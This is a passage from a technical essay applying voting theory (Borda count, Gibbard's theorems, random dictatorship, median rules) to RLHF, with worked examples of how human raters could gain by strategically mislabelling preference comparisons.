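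When there is only one rater, a corrective label harms no one at first, but it misstates her preference. If developers later reuse the label to train a reward model that can score each length separately, the chatbot will write one paragraph. An honest label would have led it to write two, the length she likes best.

Conitzer and Walsh count lost information, effort wasted on strategy, and a disadvantage to less informed voters among the harms of strategic voting. Corrective mislabelling can cause these harms too. A rater who understands the reward model gets a chatbot she likes better, while one who simply follows the instructions gets three-paragraph answers.

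With several raters, one rater's corrective label can help or harm the others, depending on what they want. Suppose three raters compare one paragraph with two, and all of them like two paragraphs best, then one, then three. If they all label honestly, the model writes three paragraphs, which they all like least. If two of them lie, it writes one paragraph, and all three are better off. Now suppose the honest rater instead likes three paragraphs best, then two, then one. Her label is the same as before, and the other two raters' lies still correct the model's mistake about their own preferences, but those lies now give her the worst result instead of the best.

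Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that exaggeration is harmless under their median method. Raters have no reason to reverse the sign of a weight, so they will only overstate the weight, which protects it from sampling error. Their formal result is that the method's upper limit on lost welfare stays the same when raters use any weakly dominant strategy. In the proof, they make the stronger claim that exaggeration can't cause a larger loss than honesty would.

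The stronger claim does not always hold. Suppose two raters each put a weight of 0.1 on warmth and a third puts a weight of −5. The median is positive, so with perfect information the method makes the model warm, although the third rater loses far more than the other two gain. With honest but noisy labels, the method sometimes estimates one of the two positive weights as negative and makes the model cold, which is better for total welfare. If the first two raters exaggerate, this error becomes rarer, and the third rater is worse off on average.

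Developers can remove many of the reasons for corrective mislabelling by using a more flexible reward model or choosing better comparisons. In the length example, they could also ask the rater to rank all three lengths and have software submit whichever label serves her best. This applies the revelation principle, which Conitzer and Walsh describe. Roughly, if a procedure works well when people act strategically, another procedure can produce the same outcomes by asking for their preferences directly and giving them no incentive to lie. A rater can easily rank three lengths, but no one could rank every policy that a language model might follow.

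An evaluator might give a 0 to a response she thinks deserves a 3 so that her opinion counts for more in the average. Better data and a more flexible reward model would not stop her, because the average would already have counted her honest score correctly.

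## What changes when a learned model combines the labels?

In RLHF, developers fit a reward model to the raters' pooled labels rather than counting votes. Under idealised conditions, the fitted scores still rank responses exactly as a Borda count of the labels would, so a rater can gain by lying, just as a voter can in a Borda election. Real training departs from those conditions in several ways, each of which changes the effect a false label can have.

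### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Suppose raters compare several responses to one prompt, every pair gets the same number of labels, n, and the reward model can give each response any score. Let W(a) be the number of labels that response a wins. At the best fit, a slight change to any one score no longer improves the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for every response a,

$$W(a) = \sum_{c \neq a} \frac{n}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(c))}}.$$

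The right-hand side is the number of wins that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts for a, so the best fit makes predicted and actual wins match. If a has a higher score than b, the formula predicts more wins for a than for b against every other response, and more than half of the labels for a when the two are compared. So a also has more actual wins than b. Ranking the responses by score therefore gives the same order as ranking them by wins, which is the Borda count.

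If one response loses every comparison, no finite scores fit best, because lowering that response's score always improves the fit. Developers can prevent this with regularisation, a small penalty on scores far from zero. A penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores adds λr(a) to the right-hand side of the equation. That term also rises with r(a), so the order stays the same.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on calculating tournament results. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell applied the result to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). They studied "hidden context", which is anything that affects a label but is never given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. In one test on artificial data, some options were worth a lot to half the raters and nothing to the other half. These options had the highest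 average value but only a middling Borda count, and the learned scores closely followed the Borda count.

Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that raters have an incentive to misreport their preferences. They infer this from the fact that voters can gain by lying under the Borda count, and do not work through an example in RLHF.

### Two false labels out of eighteen

In a small example, three raters each label all six pairs of the responses A, B, C and D. From best to worst, raters 1 and 2 rank the responses B, A, C, D, and rater 3 ranks them A, B, C, D. If all three label honestly, B wins the most comparisons. Rater 3 then flips two of her labels, marking C and D as better than B.

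| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins, honest labels | 7 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Wins, after the lie | 7 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Share of answers, honest labels | 33% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Share of answers, after the lie | 50% | 32% | 14% | 3% |

If the chatbot always gives the highest-scoring response, rater 3's lie changes its answer from B to A, her favourite. Her labels still fit a single ranking (A, C, D, B), so a consistency check would not detect the lie.

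The last two rows show what happens when the drift penalty keeps the chatbot's answers varied. They assume that β is 1, the starting model gives all four responses equally often, and regularisation is very slight. The lie now has a downside for rater 3, because the chatbot gives C or D about 17% of the time. If she values A at 1, B at 0.3 and the others at 0, lying still raises the average value she gets from the chatbot's answers, from 0.53 to 0.60. If she values B at 0.8 instead, lying lowers it from 0.87 to 0.76.

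A majority may also have a reason to lie. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), three of five people rank blue first, then red, then green, and the other two rank red first, then green, then blue. Red wins the Borda count 7 to 6, although most people prefer blue. If two of the three blue supporters falsely put red last, red drops to 5 and blue wins.

According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects replace the raw labels on each pair with the majority's verdict before fitting the model. The fitted scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote. Rater 3's lie would have no effect under this rule, because the other two raters outvote her on both pairs. Raters can still manipulate the Copeland rule in other elections, as the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies.

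### One rater for each pair

Many data sets have only one label per pair, rather than three. Suppose rater 3 labels only B–C and B–D, and the other two raters split the remaining four pairs. With honest labels, B has three wins, A two, C one and D none. If rater 3 flips both of her labels, A and C have two wins each and B and D have one each, so A comes first if ties go to the earlier letter.

No one can outvote her on those two pairs, so each false label affects the result more than before. But false labels help her only if she is assigned the right pairs. If she were assigned A–D and C–D instead, she could not stop B from winning all three of its comparisons. If she were assigned A–B, her honest label would be enough to put A first.

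The fitted scores still rank responses by wins, but those wins now depend on which rater labelled each pair. If developers pick a rater for each pair at random, each response's expected number of wins is a third of its full Borda count. But in a third of these data sets, rater 3 labels the A–B pair and A comes first, even though every rater is honest.

Dong and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF with one rater per comparison follows pairwise majorities, which the Borda count does not always do. Following majorities does not make it strategyproof, and rater 3 can still gain by flipping the B–C and B–D labels.

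### Uneven sampling of pairs

The derivation also assumed that raters see every pair equally often. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, show that the winning response can depend on which pairs are compared. Suppose three equal groups of raters rank three responses A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. With balanced data, all three responses tie. If the data contain no A–C comparisons, the best fit puts A above B and B above C, so A wins, although two-thirds of the raters prefer C to A. Leaving out A–B makes B win, and leaving out B–C makes C win.

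With three labels on each of the two remaining pairs, the plain Borda count ranks B above A, by three wins to two, but the learned model gives A the higher score. B has more wins only because it appears in twice as many comparisons.

A modified Borda description still applies if developers draw both responses in each pair independently from the same source. Halpern and colleagues explain that the scores then rank responses by their chance of beating a randomly drawn response. Common responses therefore count for more as opponents.

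This can decide whether rater 3's lie about C and D works. Let s be the share of draws that are C or D, and count a response drawn against itself as a tie. After her lie, B's lead over A in this weighted Borda count is

$$\frac{1-s}{6} - \frac{s}{3}.$$

The first term comes from B's majority over A, and the second from the wins against C and D that B loses because of the lie. The lead is negative, and the lie succeeds, only if s is above one-third. Equal sampling makes s one-half. If developers instead sample from a chatbot that already answers A or B 80% of the time, s is one-fifth. B then stays first, and the lie only makes C and D look better than they are.

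Near-duplicates can have the opposite effect. Language models often produce the same answer in many wordings, and Halpern and colleagues report that adding near-copies of a response can change other responses' scores. D might be a slightly worse paraphrase of C. Without D, s would be exactly one-third under equal sampling, and the lie would only tie A with B. Adding D makes the lie succeed. Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to responses in crowded regions. If C and D together counted as one response, the lie would again only tie A with B.

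Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, found that the choice of comparisons can have even larger effects. They studied Identity Preference Optimization, a relative of direct preference optimization whose exact solution has a simple formula. For some sets of preferences, changing only the sampling can move the best response to any rank except last. These preferences contain no cycles, so it is clear which response is best.

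They also found that sampling never changes the order for a large class of preferences, those that get stronger as two responses get further apart in the ranking. Preferences have this property if all the raters' labels follow one Bradley–Terry formula. Developers therefore have less to worry about when people mostly agree and differ only by random noise. Raters also have less reason to lie in that case, because they want similar things.

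Many companies repeat the process, using the newly trained model to generate the next set of comparisons. Chen and colleagues show that this loop can make the model oscillate or collapse onto a few responses if updates are aggressive and most samples come from the current model. They did not study dishonest raters, so it isn't clear whether the effect of a false label in an early round would fade or grow.

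Even when raters are honest, whoever picks the pairs of responses they compare may have a lot of influence. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares the average utility that RLHF achieves with the best achievable. When training limits how far the model can drift from its starting point, the worst-case ratio of the best to the achieved utility can be unbounded, depending on how developers sample the pairs. A stakeholder who could influence the sampling might not need to falsify any labels to sway the result.

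### A reward model with limited features

So far, we have assumed that the reward model can score each response independently. Real reward models calculate scores from features that responses share. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove that this can make a reward model score one response above another that every rater prefers. Their proof uses linear rewards and assumes that every rater compares every pair, so neither missing data nor uneven sampling causes the problem.

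In a version of their example, three responses X, Y and Z have the following amounts of detail and warmth. Eight raters like both qualities equally. Four dislike detail and don't care about warmth.

| | Detail | Warmth | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Y | 1 | 1 | 0.47 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Eight raters rank response X first, Y second and Z third, and four rank them in the reverse order, so every pair splits eight to four. The best fit spaces the scores evenly. X has one more unit of detail than Y, and Y has one more unit each of detail and warmth than Z. For the two score gaps to be equal, warmth must have a weight of zero.

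Ge and colleagues then add a near-copy of each response, which hardly changes the fit. Suppose the copy of Z has 0.01 less detail and 0.02 more warmth. All twelve raters prefer the copy to Z and label it that way. The reward model still scores the copy below Z, because it gives weight to detail but none to warmth.

The learned model is not computing a Borda count here, since a Borda count would never rank a response above one that everyone prefers to it. The effect of a false label also becomes harder to predict. The labels comparing Z with its copy have almost no effect, because the two responses are so similar. But suppose one of the eight raters falsely marks Y as better than X, and Y's copy as better than X's copy. The weight on detail falls to about 0.23 and the weight on warmth rises to about 0.35, which moves the copy of Z above Z even though her false labels were about other responses.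 She probably wouldn't want to do this, because it also lowers the score of X, her favourite.

A more flexible reward model does not necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that the failure can also occur when rewards are polynomials of any fixed degree or small neural networks with one hidden layer. They describe the model as having limited capacity, and comparisons between very different responses, or of a common kind, have more influence over how training uses it. By the same logic, a strategic rater might gain more from false labels on those comparisons.

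For linear rewards, Hollender and Kraiczy show that developers can restore unanimity, under idealised assumptions, by spreading the comparisons evenly over all directions in the space of features. Ge and colleagues instead design a new rule based on majority votes. Under their rule, a response in first place stays there if a rater moves it up her ranking, so a rater can't make her favourite win by pretending to like it less. This property doesn't rule out rater 3's kind of lie, which pushed down a rival.

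If B and C have the same features, the model must give them the same score, so a label comparing them has no effect, whether it is honest or false. More detailed features let the model learn more from honest labels, but Dong and colleagues show that the added detail also exposes more disagreements that no single set of scores can fit. In their experiments, a medium level of detail often fitted the data best.

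### Labels that reach other prompts

Developers want a reward model to generalise, so that labels on a few thousand prompts improve the answers to millions of others. In one example, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained three reward models on a public data set from Anthropic, in which raters judged some conversations for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They then tested the models on jailbreaks from a different source. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

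| Labels used in training | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Adding the harmlessness labels halved how often the reward model scored the harmful answer higher on prompts that none of those raters had labelled. The raters were presumably honest, but false labels could affect the scores on other prompts in the same way.

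Generalisation can even give a rater a reason to lie when she would otherwise have none. Suppose a chatbot can answer a recipe question and a medical question either warmly or briskly. Rater 1 wants both answers warm, and rater 2 wants both brisk. Rater 3 wants a brisk recipe answer, which she values at 0.3, and a warm medical answer, which she values at 1. If the reward model scores the two prompts separately, each is a choice between two options. With β at 1, honest labels give rater 3 each of the answers she wants two-thirds of the time, which is worth 0.87 to her on average. She can't improve on this by lying.

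Now suppose the reward model has a single weight for warmth on both prompts. The six honest labels split three to three, so the chatbot is warm half the time on each prompt, which is worth 0.65 to her. If she falsely marks the warm recipe as better, four of the six labels favour warmth. The chatbot is then warm two-thirds of the time on both prompts, which is worth 0.77 to her. Her lie partly makes up for the model's inability to represent what she wants, and she would tell it even if she were the only rater. It also gives rater 2 fewer brisk medical answers.

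The Borda count does not describe this result, because the two prompts affected each other even though no one compared a recipe with a medical answer. A false label affects more answers than it would in an election on one prompt, but the rater has less control over the effects. Rater 3 had to give up some brisk recipes, and in a real model her label might also change answers to questions she has never thought about.

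Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest learning a range of possible scores for each response, so that developers can see where raters disagree. Training can then favour responses that score well even near the bottom of their range. In one version, the share of cases where the reward model preferred harmful answers fell to 13.4%. The method could also give raters a new way to manipulate training, since someone who dislikes a response might stop training from favouring it by making opinion about it look more divided than it is.

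### Is learning different from voting?

Standard reward learning assumes that labels are noisy measurements of one underlying truth. On that assumption, a false label is bad data rather than a strategic vote, and voting theory is arguably the wrong tool. The assumption is reasonable for questions with a right answer that all the raters want the model to learn. Ge and colleagues argue that it fits less well when people disagree because their values differ. Training then has to settle the disagreement somehow, even if no one intended to hold a vote.

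The general theorem also doesn't require anyone to count votes. A training run is a game form because it turns labels into a policy, and Kleine Buening and colleagues define strategyproofness over that whole process. The Borda result helpfully identifies a familiar rule inside the training process, but the theorem doesn't depend on it. If the theorem's conditions hold, it applies however complicated the reward model is. Randomness in training or in the model's answers needs separate treatment.

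Changing the loss function wouldn't avoid the theorem. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes Differential Voting, a method for building a chosen voting rule into the loss. Developers could use it to replace the Borda count with a rule that selects the response that beats every other in head-to-head majority votes, if there is one. That might be fairer to majorities, but the new rule would still turn labels into a policy, so the theorem would apply under the same conditions.

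When a learned model combines the labels, a strategic rater no longer has a simple rule for choosing which false labels to give. Under the Borda count, rater 3 could help A by marking its main rival, B, as worse than C and D. In a real training run, she may never see those pairs, or the reward model may not distinguish the responses. If C and D are rare among the samples, the same two false labels leave B in first place and make the chatbot slightly more likely to give the answers she likes least.

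## Does it matter that the model answers at random?

Gibbard's 1973 proof covers voting systems "in which chance plays no role". Chance enters RLHF in several places, most visibly when a chatbot gives different answers to the same prompt. Allowing chance makes possible an interesting kind of strategyproof rule, the *random dictatorship*, which draws one person at random and selects that person's favourite outcome. It adds little else that is attractive, although under rather special conditions ordinary RLHF is a random dictatorship.

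### Noisy labels, training runs and sampled answers

A rater may label the same comparison differently on different days. If she can always mark whichever response she likes, any randomness in her labels is part of her strategy, and the original theorem still applies. If she sometimes clicks the wrong button, she can't fully control her labels, whatever her strategy, and her mistakes count as chance in the procedure, like votes that a faulty machine misreads.

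Training also involves chance. Developers typically start some of the reward model's weights at random values and feed in the labels in random order, so two runs on the same labels can produce slightly different models. For any fixed set of random numbers, training is a game form without chance, but a rater who doesn't know the numbers can only judge her labels by their average effect. For example, if the software draws one rater at random and trains only on her labels, she becomes a dictator only once she is drawn.

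The finished model then samples its answers at random, but it is less clear that this makes the outcome random. Training has produced one policy, which assigns a fixed probability to each possible answer. If people can rank whole policies in any order, that policy is a single outcome, and the 1973 theorem applies as before.

Some people might have such preferences. Suppose users ask a chatbot which of two parties has the better tax plan. Someone who cares about fairness may like best a policy that names each party half the time, because it favours neither across millions of conversations. A party supporter may care only about how often the chatbot names her party. She treats a policy as a lottery over responses and values it at the average value of those responses, so she can't like the half-and-half policy best. If everyone judges policies this way, preferences over policies are restricted,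 and we need a theorem about lotteries. Kleine Buening et al. and Wojtowicz et al. both assume that raters judge policies by averages.

Developers can also remove this source of randomness by making the chatbot always give its highest-scoring response. The outcome for each prompt is then a single response, and the original theorem is relevant again if at least three responses can score highest.

### Drawing a ballot from a hat

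In his 1977 paper, Gibbard studied schemes in which ranked ballots determine each option's probability of winning. A voter who values option x at U(x) judges a lottery p by its expected utility,

$$U(p)=\sum_x U(x)\,p(x).$$

A scheme is strategyproof if no voter can raise this number by submitting a false ranking, whatever utilities lie behind her true one.

Suppose nine raters choose between responses A, B and C. Four like A best, four like B best, and one likes C best. Ties go to A. The rater who likes C best values it at 1, B at 0.8 and A at 0.

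| | A | B | C | Average value to C's supporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, she names C | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Plurality, she names B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.80 |
| Random dictatorship, she names C | 44.4% | 44.4% | 11.1% | 0.47 |
| Random dictatorship, she names B | 44.4% | 55.6% | 0% | 0.44 |

Under plurality, she gains by naming B, because her vote breaks the tie. Under random dictatorship, her ballot matters only if it is drawn, and naming B then gets her B instead of C. Lying moves one-ninth of the probability from her first choice to her second, so it can't help her, however the other eight vote.

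Gibbard gives another strategyproof scheme, which draws two options at random and decides between them by majority vote. A voter who misreports her preference between the two can only push the result towards the one she likes less. But the scheme can reject a response that every rater likes best. If ten responses are available, that response wins only if it is drawn, which happens 20% of the time.

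He called these examples "unattractive" and then proved that every strategyproof scheme is similar to them. Each is a probability mixture of schemes that are either duple or *unilateral*, meaning that only one person's ballot has any effect. A unilateral scheme need not be dictatorial. For example, it might choose one particular rater's favourite from a shortlist of five responses, or toss a coin between her two favourites.

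If a scheme must also never select an option when everyone prefers some other option, then with at least three options only random dictatorships remain, possibly with unequal chances for different people. Gibbard credits this corollary to Hugo Sonnenschein. Under the stronger requirement that the scheme never produce a lottery when everyone would prefer a different lottery, only an ordinary dictatorship remains. Random dictatorship fails this requirement when, for example, two raters each value their own favourite response at 1, the other's favourite at 0, and a third response at 0.9. Both would rather have the third response for certain than toss a coin between their favourites.

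Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005) point out in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* that if a voter swaps two neighbouring options on her ballot, a strategyproof scheme based on rankings can change only the probabilities of those two options. This gives us a quick test for RLHF. In the earlier example with ten raters, a rater who ranked the responses A, B, C falsely marked C as better than B. The trained model then answered A 39.8% of the time, up from 37.8%. Since a label about B and C changed the probability of A, that training procedure can't be strategyproof.

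### From ballots to labels

Raters don't submit ballots, but *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) extends Gibbard's earlier result to procedures in which people can take any kind of action, provided that the numbers of people, actions and alternatives are finite. Labels meet this condition, since even a rater who compares a thousand pairs has a finite number of possible strategies.

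Gibbard proved that if every player in such a game form has a dominant strategy, whatever her utilities, the game form must again be a mixture of unilateral and duple ones. This holds at least when players use only strategies from a set that contains a dominant one for every utility scale. The result is the closest replacement for the original theorem when raters judge a policy by its average answer to a prompt. If training isn't such a mixture, then for some utilities, some rater has no labelling strategy that is best whatever the others do.

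The 1977 theorem also left out strength of preference, because a ranking can't express it. RLHF labels can reflect it when raters with a stronger preference choose the same response more consistently. In 1980, Aanund Hylland studied schemes in which people report how much they value each option. He showed that with at least three options, such a scheme is strategyproof and unanimous if and only if it is a random dictatorship. Unanimous means that an option is certain to win if everyone likes it best. So a scheme with these two properties can use only people's first choices, even when they can report how strongly they feel. Hylland never published the result, but Dutta and colleagues later gave a simpler proof.

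This theorem doesn't directly cover standard RLHF with a drift penalty, because the penalty keeps some probability on other responses even when all the raters share a favourite. The theorem also assumes that people can have arbitrarily slight preferences. Dutta and colleagues found strategyproof and unanimous schemes other than random dictatorship for people who can't perceive differences in value below a certain size. But if such schemes converge as that size shrinks to zero, they converge to random dictatorship.

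Adding a little chance to a rule doesn't help either. Barberà (1977), in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance*, proved that a rule which meets a unanimity condition and leaves little enough to chance is either manipulable or dictatorial. The Duggan–Schwartz theorem, which is sometimes cited here too, concerns rules that return a set of tied winners without specifying how to break the tie. It shows that, under mild conditions, these rules are also manipulable unless one particular voter's favourite is always in the set.

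### The welfare bound when rules can use chance

Dutta and colleagues illustrate the main weakness of random dictatorship with an example of a thousand voters who all have different favourites but the same second choice. That second choice might be an excellent compromise, but random dictatorship never selects it.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that with k raters, a strategyproof method can't guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible welfare. They extend this bound to methods that involve chance by using elections like the following. Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite response worth 1 to them, and all share a second choice worth almost 1. Every other response is worth almost nothing to them. The shared second choice could be any of a thousand compromise responses, which gives a thousand different elections.

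In any mixture of dictatorial and duple rules, the dictatorial rules never select the compromise. Each duple rule can select only two responses, so for at least one of the thousand compromises, the chance of drawing a duple rule that can select it is at most 0.2%. In the election where that response is the shared second choice, it adds at most 0.02 to expected total welfare (0.2% of 10). Any other response has a total value of at most about 1. The mixture therefore achieves at most about 1.02, while the compromise would have given nearly 10.

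This proof needs repair in two places. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite the 1978 theorem but write "dictatorial" where Gibbard uses the broader term "unilateral". A rule that picks rater 1's favourite from a shortlist of the thousand compromises is unilateral and strategyproof, and it selects the shared second choice in each of these elections. The proof also converts each ranking into a single set of utilities, so it guarantees honesty only for voters with exactly those utilities, whereas the theorem requires it for all utilities that fit the ranking.

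Hylland's theorem avoids both problems for unanimous methods. Such a method has to be a random dictatorship, so it never selects the compromise, and the bound of 1/k holds. The bound may well hold for other methods too, but this argument doesn't prove it.

An equal random dictatorship reaches the bound when every rater values her favourite response at 1 and no response at less than zero. With k raters, each gets her favourite at least one time in k, so the expected total value is at least 1, and the best possible total is at most k. An ordinary dictatorship also guarantees a total of at least 1, but the other raters may get nothing.

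### A random dictatorship inside ordinary RLHF

No AI company trains a chatbot by picking one rater at random. But Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model could give the same average results as that random choice, and that ordinary pooled RLHF can produce such a model without anyone intending it.

They describe the use of a model as a stream of two-way choices. For each choice z, the model picks one of two responses at random, with probabilities that follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Rater n's utility is

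$$U_n(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_z\Big[(\alpha_z\cdot\theta_n)\big(\sigma(\alpha_z\cdot\theta)-\tfrac12\big)\Big].$$

Here $\alpha_z$ is the difference between the two responses' features, $\theta_n$ and $\theta$ are the rater's and the model's weights, and σ converts a difference in scores into a probability. Subtracting ½ gives a value of zero to a model that always picks each response with probability ½.

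Suppose two of three raters want warm answers to a question and one wants brisk ones. A company could train one ideal model for each rater, then pick one of the three at random for everyone to use. It could instead pick a rater's model at random each time a user asks the question. Or it could train a single model in which the warm answer scores log 2, or about 0.7 points, higher than the brisk one, so that the model is warm two-thirds of the time. Each rater gets the same average value from all three arrangements. The choice could still matter to someone who cares about more than averages, because the first arrangement carries a one-in-three chance that every user gets a brisk answer every time.

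This works for any number of questions, though the match is sometimes only approximate. If all three raters want warm answers, a random dictatorship always gives warm answers, while a model with finite scores can only come very close to that. In general, a single model matches the random dictatorship exactly if the target lies strictly inside the range of average results that such models can produce. Otherwise, developers can make the match as close as they like.

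For pooled RLHF to be a random dictatorship, all the following have to be true:

- The raters' preferences are linear in the features that the model uses.
- Users bring the same mix of two-way choices as the raters labelled.
- Training fits the labels as well as possible, without a penalty on large scores.
- Raters mark the response they prefer every time, without noise.
- Each rater supplies the same share of the labels on every choice.

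If only the last condition fails, because one rater labels most of the recipe questions and another most of the medical ones, training is still strategyproof in this model. Each rater has more influence on the topic she labels most.

Without the condition about noise, raters gain by exaggerating. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the gap between noisy pooled RLHF and a random dictatorship shrinks exponentially as raters become more decisive. Suppose 100 raters have equal influence over a single two-way choice. A rater who values A one point above B and answers honestly marks A 73% of the time. By always marking A, she can raise the model's rate of answering A by 0.27 percentage points. If she values A five points above B, she already marks it 99.3% of the time, so always marking it adds less than 0.01 percentage points.

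### The Borda count as a set of probabilities

We saw earlier that the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, which voters can manipulate. This is compatible with the random dictatorship result. Both follow from the same equation, which sets each response's predicted wins equal to its actual wins.

If the model later faces the same pairs, it gives each response as often as that response is predicted to win. A response's share of the answers is therefore its Borda count divided by the total number of labels. A false label that favours C over B moves probability from B to C and doesn't change A's. Using Borda counts as probabilities is strategyproof, although selecting the response with the highest count is manipulable. Using them as probabilities amounts to drawing a pair of responses and a rater at random, then giving the response she marked.

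In the example with ten raters, much depends on how people use the model. The liar values A at 1, B at 0.1 and C at 0, but marks C as better than B.

| | A | B | C | Average value to the liar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model chooses among all three, honest labels | 37.8% | 51.3% | 10.9% | 0.429 |
| Model chooses among all three, after the lie | 39.8% | 46.0% | 14.2% | 0.444 |
| Model faces the same pairs as raters, honest labels | 40.0% | 46.7% | 13.3% | 0.447 |
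| Model faces the same pairs as raters, after the lie | 40.0% | 43.3% | 16.7% | 0.443 |

With the same labels and fitted scores, her lie helps her when the model chooses among all three responses at once but hurts her when it chooses between only two at a time.

Even when the model chooses between only two answers at a time, lying can still benefit the labeler if users bring a different mix of choices. Suppose users only need the model to choose between A and B. The false label about C lowers B's score, which raises the model's rate of answering A from 42% to 46%.

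A chatbot normally chooses among a vast number of possible responses, so the top half of the table matches ordinary use more closely. The random dictatorship result better fits a model that decides between two options, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney, and whose raters labelled a representative sample of those decisions.

### What random dictatorship costs

A random dictatorship doesn't account for how much is at stake for each person. Suppose 99 raters prefer brisk answers to a medical question by 0.01 each, and one rater prefers warm answers by 2. Always answering warmly gives the group a total benefit of 2, compared with 0.99 for always answering briskly. If each rater is equally likely to be the dictator, the model answers briskly 99% of the time, which gives a lower total than choosing by coin toss.

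Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, whatever fixed chance each person has of being drawn, there are preferences for which random dictatorship achieves an arbitrarily small share of the best possible welfare. The floor of 1/k doesn't apply because they measure welfare relative to a coin toss, so a person who does worse than the coin toss has negative welfare, which can cancel out other people's gains. They also show that random dictatorship loses little welfare when people's preferences are close together.

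Their data suggest that the worst case is uncommon. They fitted preferences to people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, and calculated the welfare each method would produce. In all four data sets, random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the best possible welfare, and it lost less where majorities were larger. Some of the 2,387 annotators in the chatbot data would do worse under random dictatorship than if the model tossed a coin, but the same was true of ordinary RLHF and even of the model that maximised total welfare.

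Rules other than random dictatorship may also be worth having. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that linear preferences allow other strategyproof rules, including some that settle each query by a separate vote. They also find that under any strategyproof rule, each rater in effect faces a menu of possible model behaviours that depends only on what the other raters report, and the rule gives her the item she likes best.

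Everyone gets the same model, so that model has to be every rater's favourite from her own menu at once. Which menus make this possible is a long-standing open problem when raters maximise expected utility, even for lotteries over a finite list of alternatives. Hylland's theorem solves it for unanimous rules on such a list, meaning rules that always choose the raters' shared favourite when they have one. The theorem doesn't cover a chatbot trained with a drift penalty, because the chatbot sometimes gives another answer even when every rater has the same favourite.

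## What if raters could not hold just any preference?

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that voters can hold any preferences. If their preferences have a known structure, a voting rule only has to work for preferences with that structure, and it may then avoid manipulation without having a dictator. Whether this helps with RLHF depends on how people disagree about model behaviour, and there is little evidence about that.

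### Preferences along a line

Suppose raters disagree only about how long a chatbot's answers should be. Each rater has an ideal length, and moving further from it in either direction makes an answer worse for her. Economists call such preferences *single-peaked*. Raters can still disagree widely, but of the more than three and a half million possible rankings of ten lengths, only 512 are single-peaked.

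If every rater states her ideal length and the chatbot uses the median, no one can gain by lying. A rater whose ideal is below the median wants to lower it, but naming an even lower number doesn't change it, and naming a number above the median can only raise it. The reverse is true for a rater whose ideal is above the median, and the rater in the middle already has what she wants.

A median would also have been unaffected when the evaluator in Conitzer and colleagues' example rated a response 0 instead of 3 to pull the average down. The other two ratings are both 6, so the median is 6 either way.

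In 1980, the economist Hervé Moulin described a family of voting rules based on the median. Developers can add fixed votes, often called phantom voters, before taking the median. With ratings of 3, 6 and 6 and two phantoms at 0, the median of the five numbers is 3. With three raters, this rule always selects the lowest real rating, which might suit a question about safety. A phantom at 0 and another at 10 cancel out and leave the ordinary median. All these rules are strategyproof, treat raters alike and have no dictator.

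Conitzer and colleagues add the condition that the evaluator's only goal is to bring the median rating closer to her own. With that goal, she can't gain by misreporting a rating. But a stakeholder usually cares more about which response wins, and misreporting can help her change that. Suppose a chatbot gives whichever of two responses has the higher median rating. Rater 1 thinks X deserves a 7 and Y an 8. The other two raters give X a 3 and a 6, and both give Y a 5. If rater 1 is honest, X wins by 6 to 5. If she gives X a 0, its median drops to 3 and Y, the response she prefers, wins.

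Single-peaked preferences don't make ordinary RLHF strategyproof either. Suppose three raters compare a short, a medium and a long answer. Rater 1 ranks them short, medium, long; rater 2 ranks them medium, short, long; and rater 3 ranks them long, medium, short. All three rankings are single-peaked, and with honest labels the medium answer wins the most comparisons. If rater 1 falsely marks long as better than medium, each answer wins three comparisons, and the short answer wins if ties go to the shorter answer.

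Taking a majority vote on each pair before training would not stop her. Her one false label creates a cycle in which medium beats short, short beats long, and long beats medium. Developers could prevent this by rejecting any rater's set of labels that doesn't fit a single-peaked ranking. With an odd number of raters, majority voting would then always select the median rater's favourite. But developers would have to restrict what raters can report as well as rely on what they prefer, and they would need to know in advance the line along which preferences are single-peaked.

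Length is a plausible candidate for such a line, but willingness to answer a risky question may not be. Someone might like a full answer best, a clear refusal second, and a vague half-answer least, because it wastes the user's time. Her preferences would then have two peaks, one at each end of the line. Researchers could test whether preferences are single-peaked by having people rank five answers that run from one extreme to the other. Only 16 of the 120 possible rankings are single-peaked, so random rankings would pass about 13% of the time.

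The survey in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) suggests that one line is not enough to describe people's preferences, though it did not run that test. It asked 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India about responses whose values varied along two dimensions, one from traditional to secular and the other concerning self-expression. People differed widely in what they preferred, even within the US.

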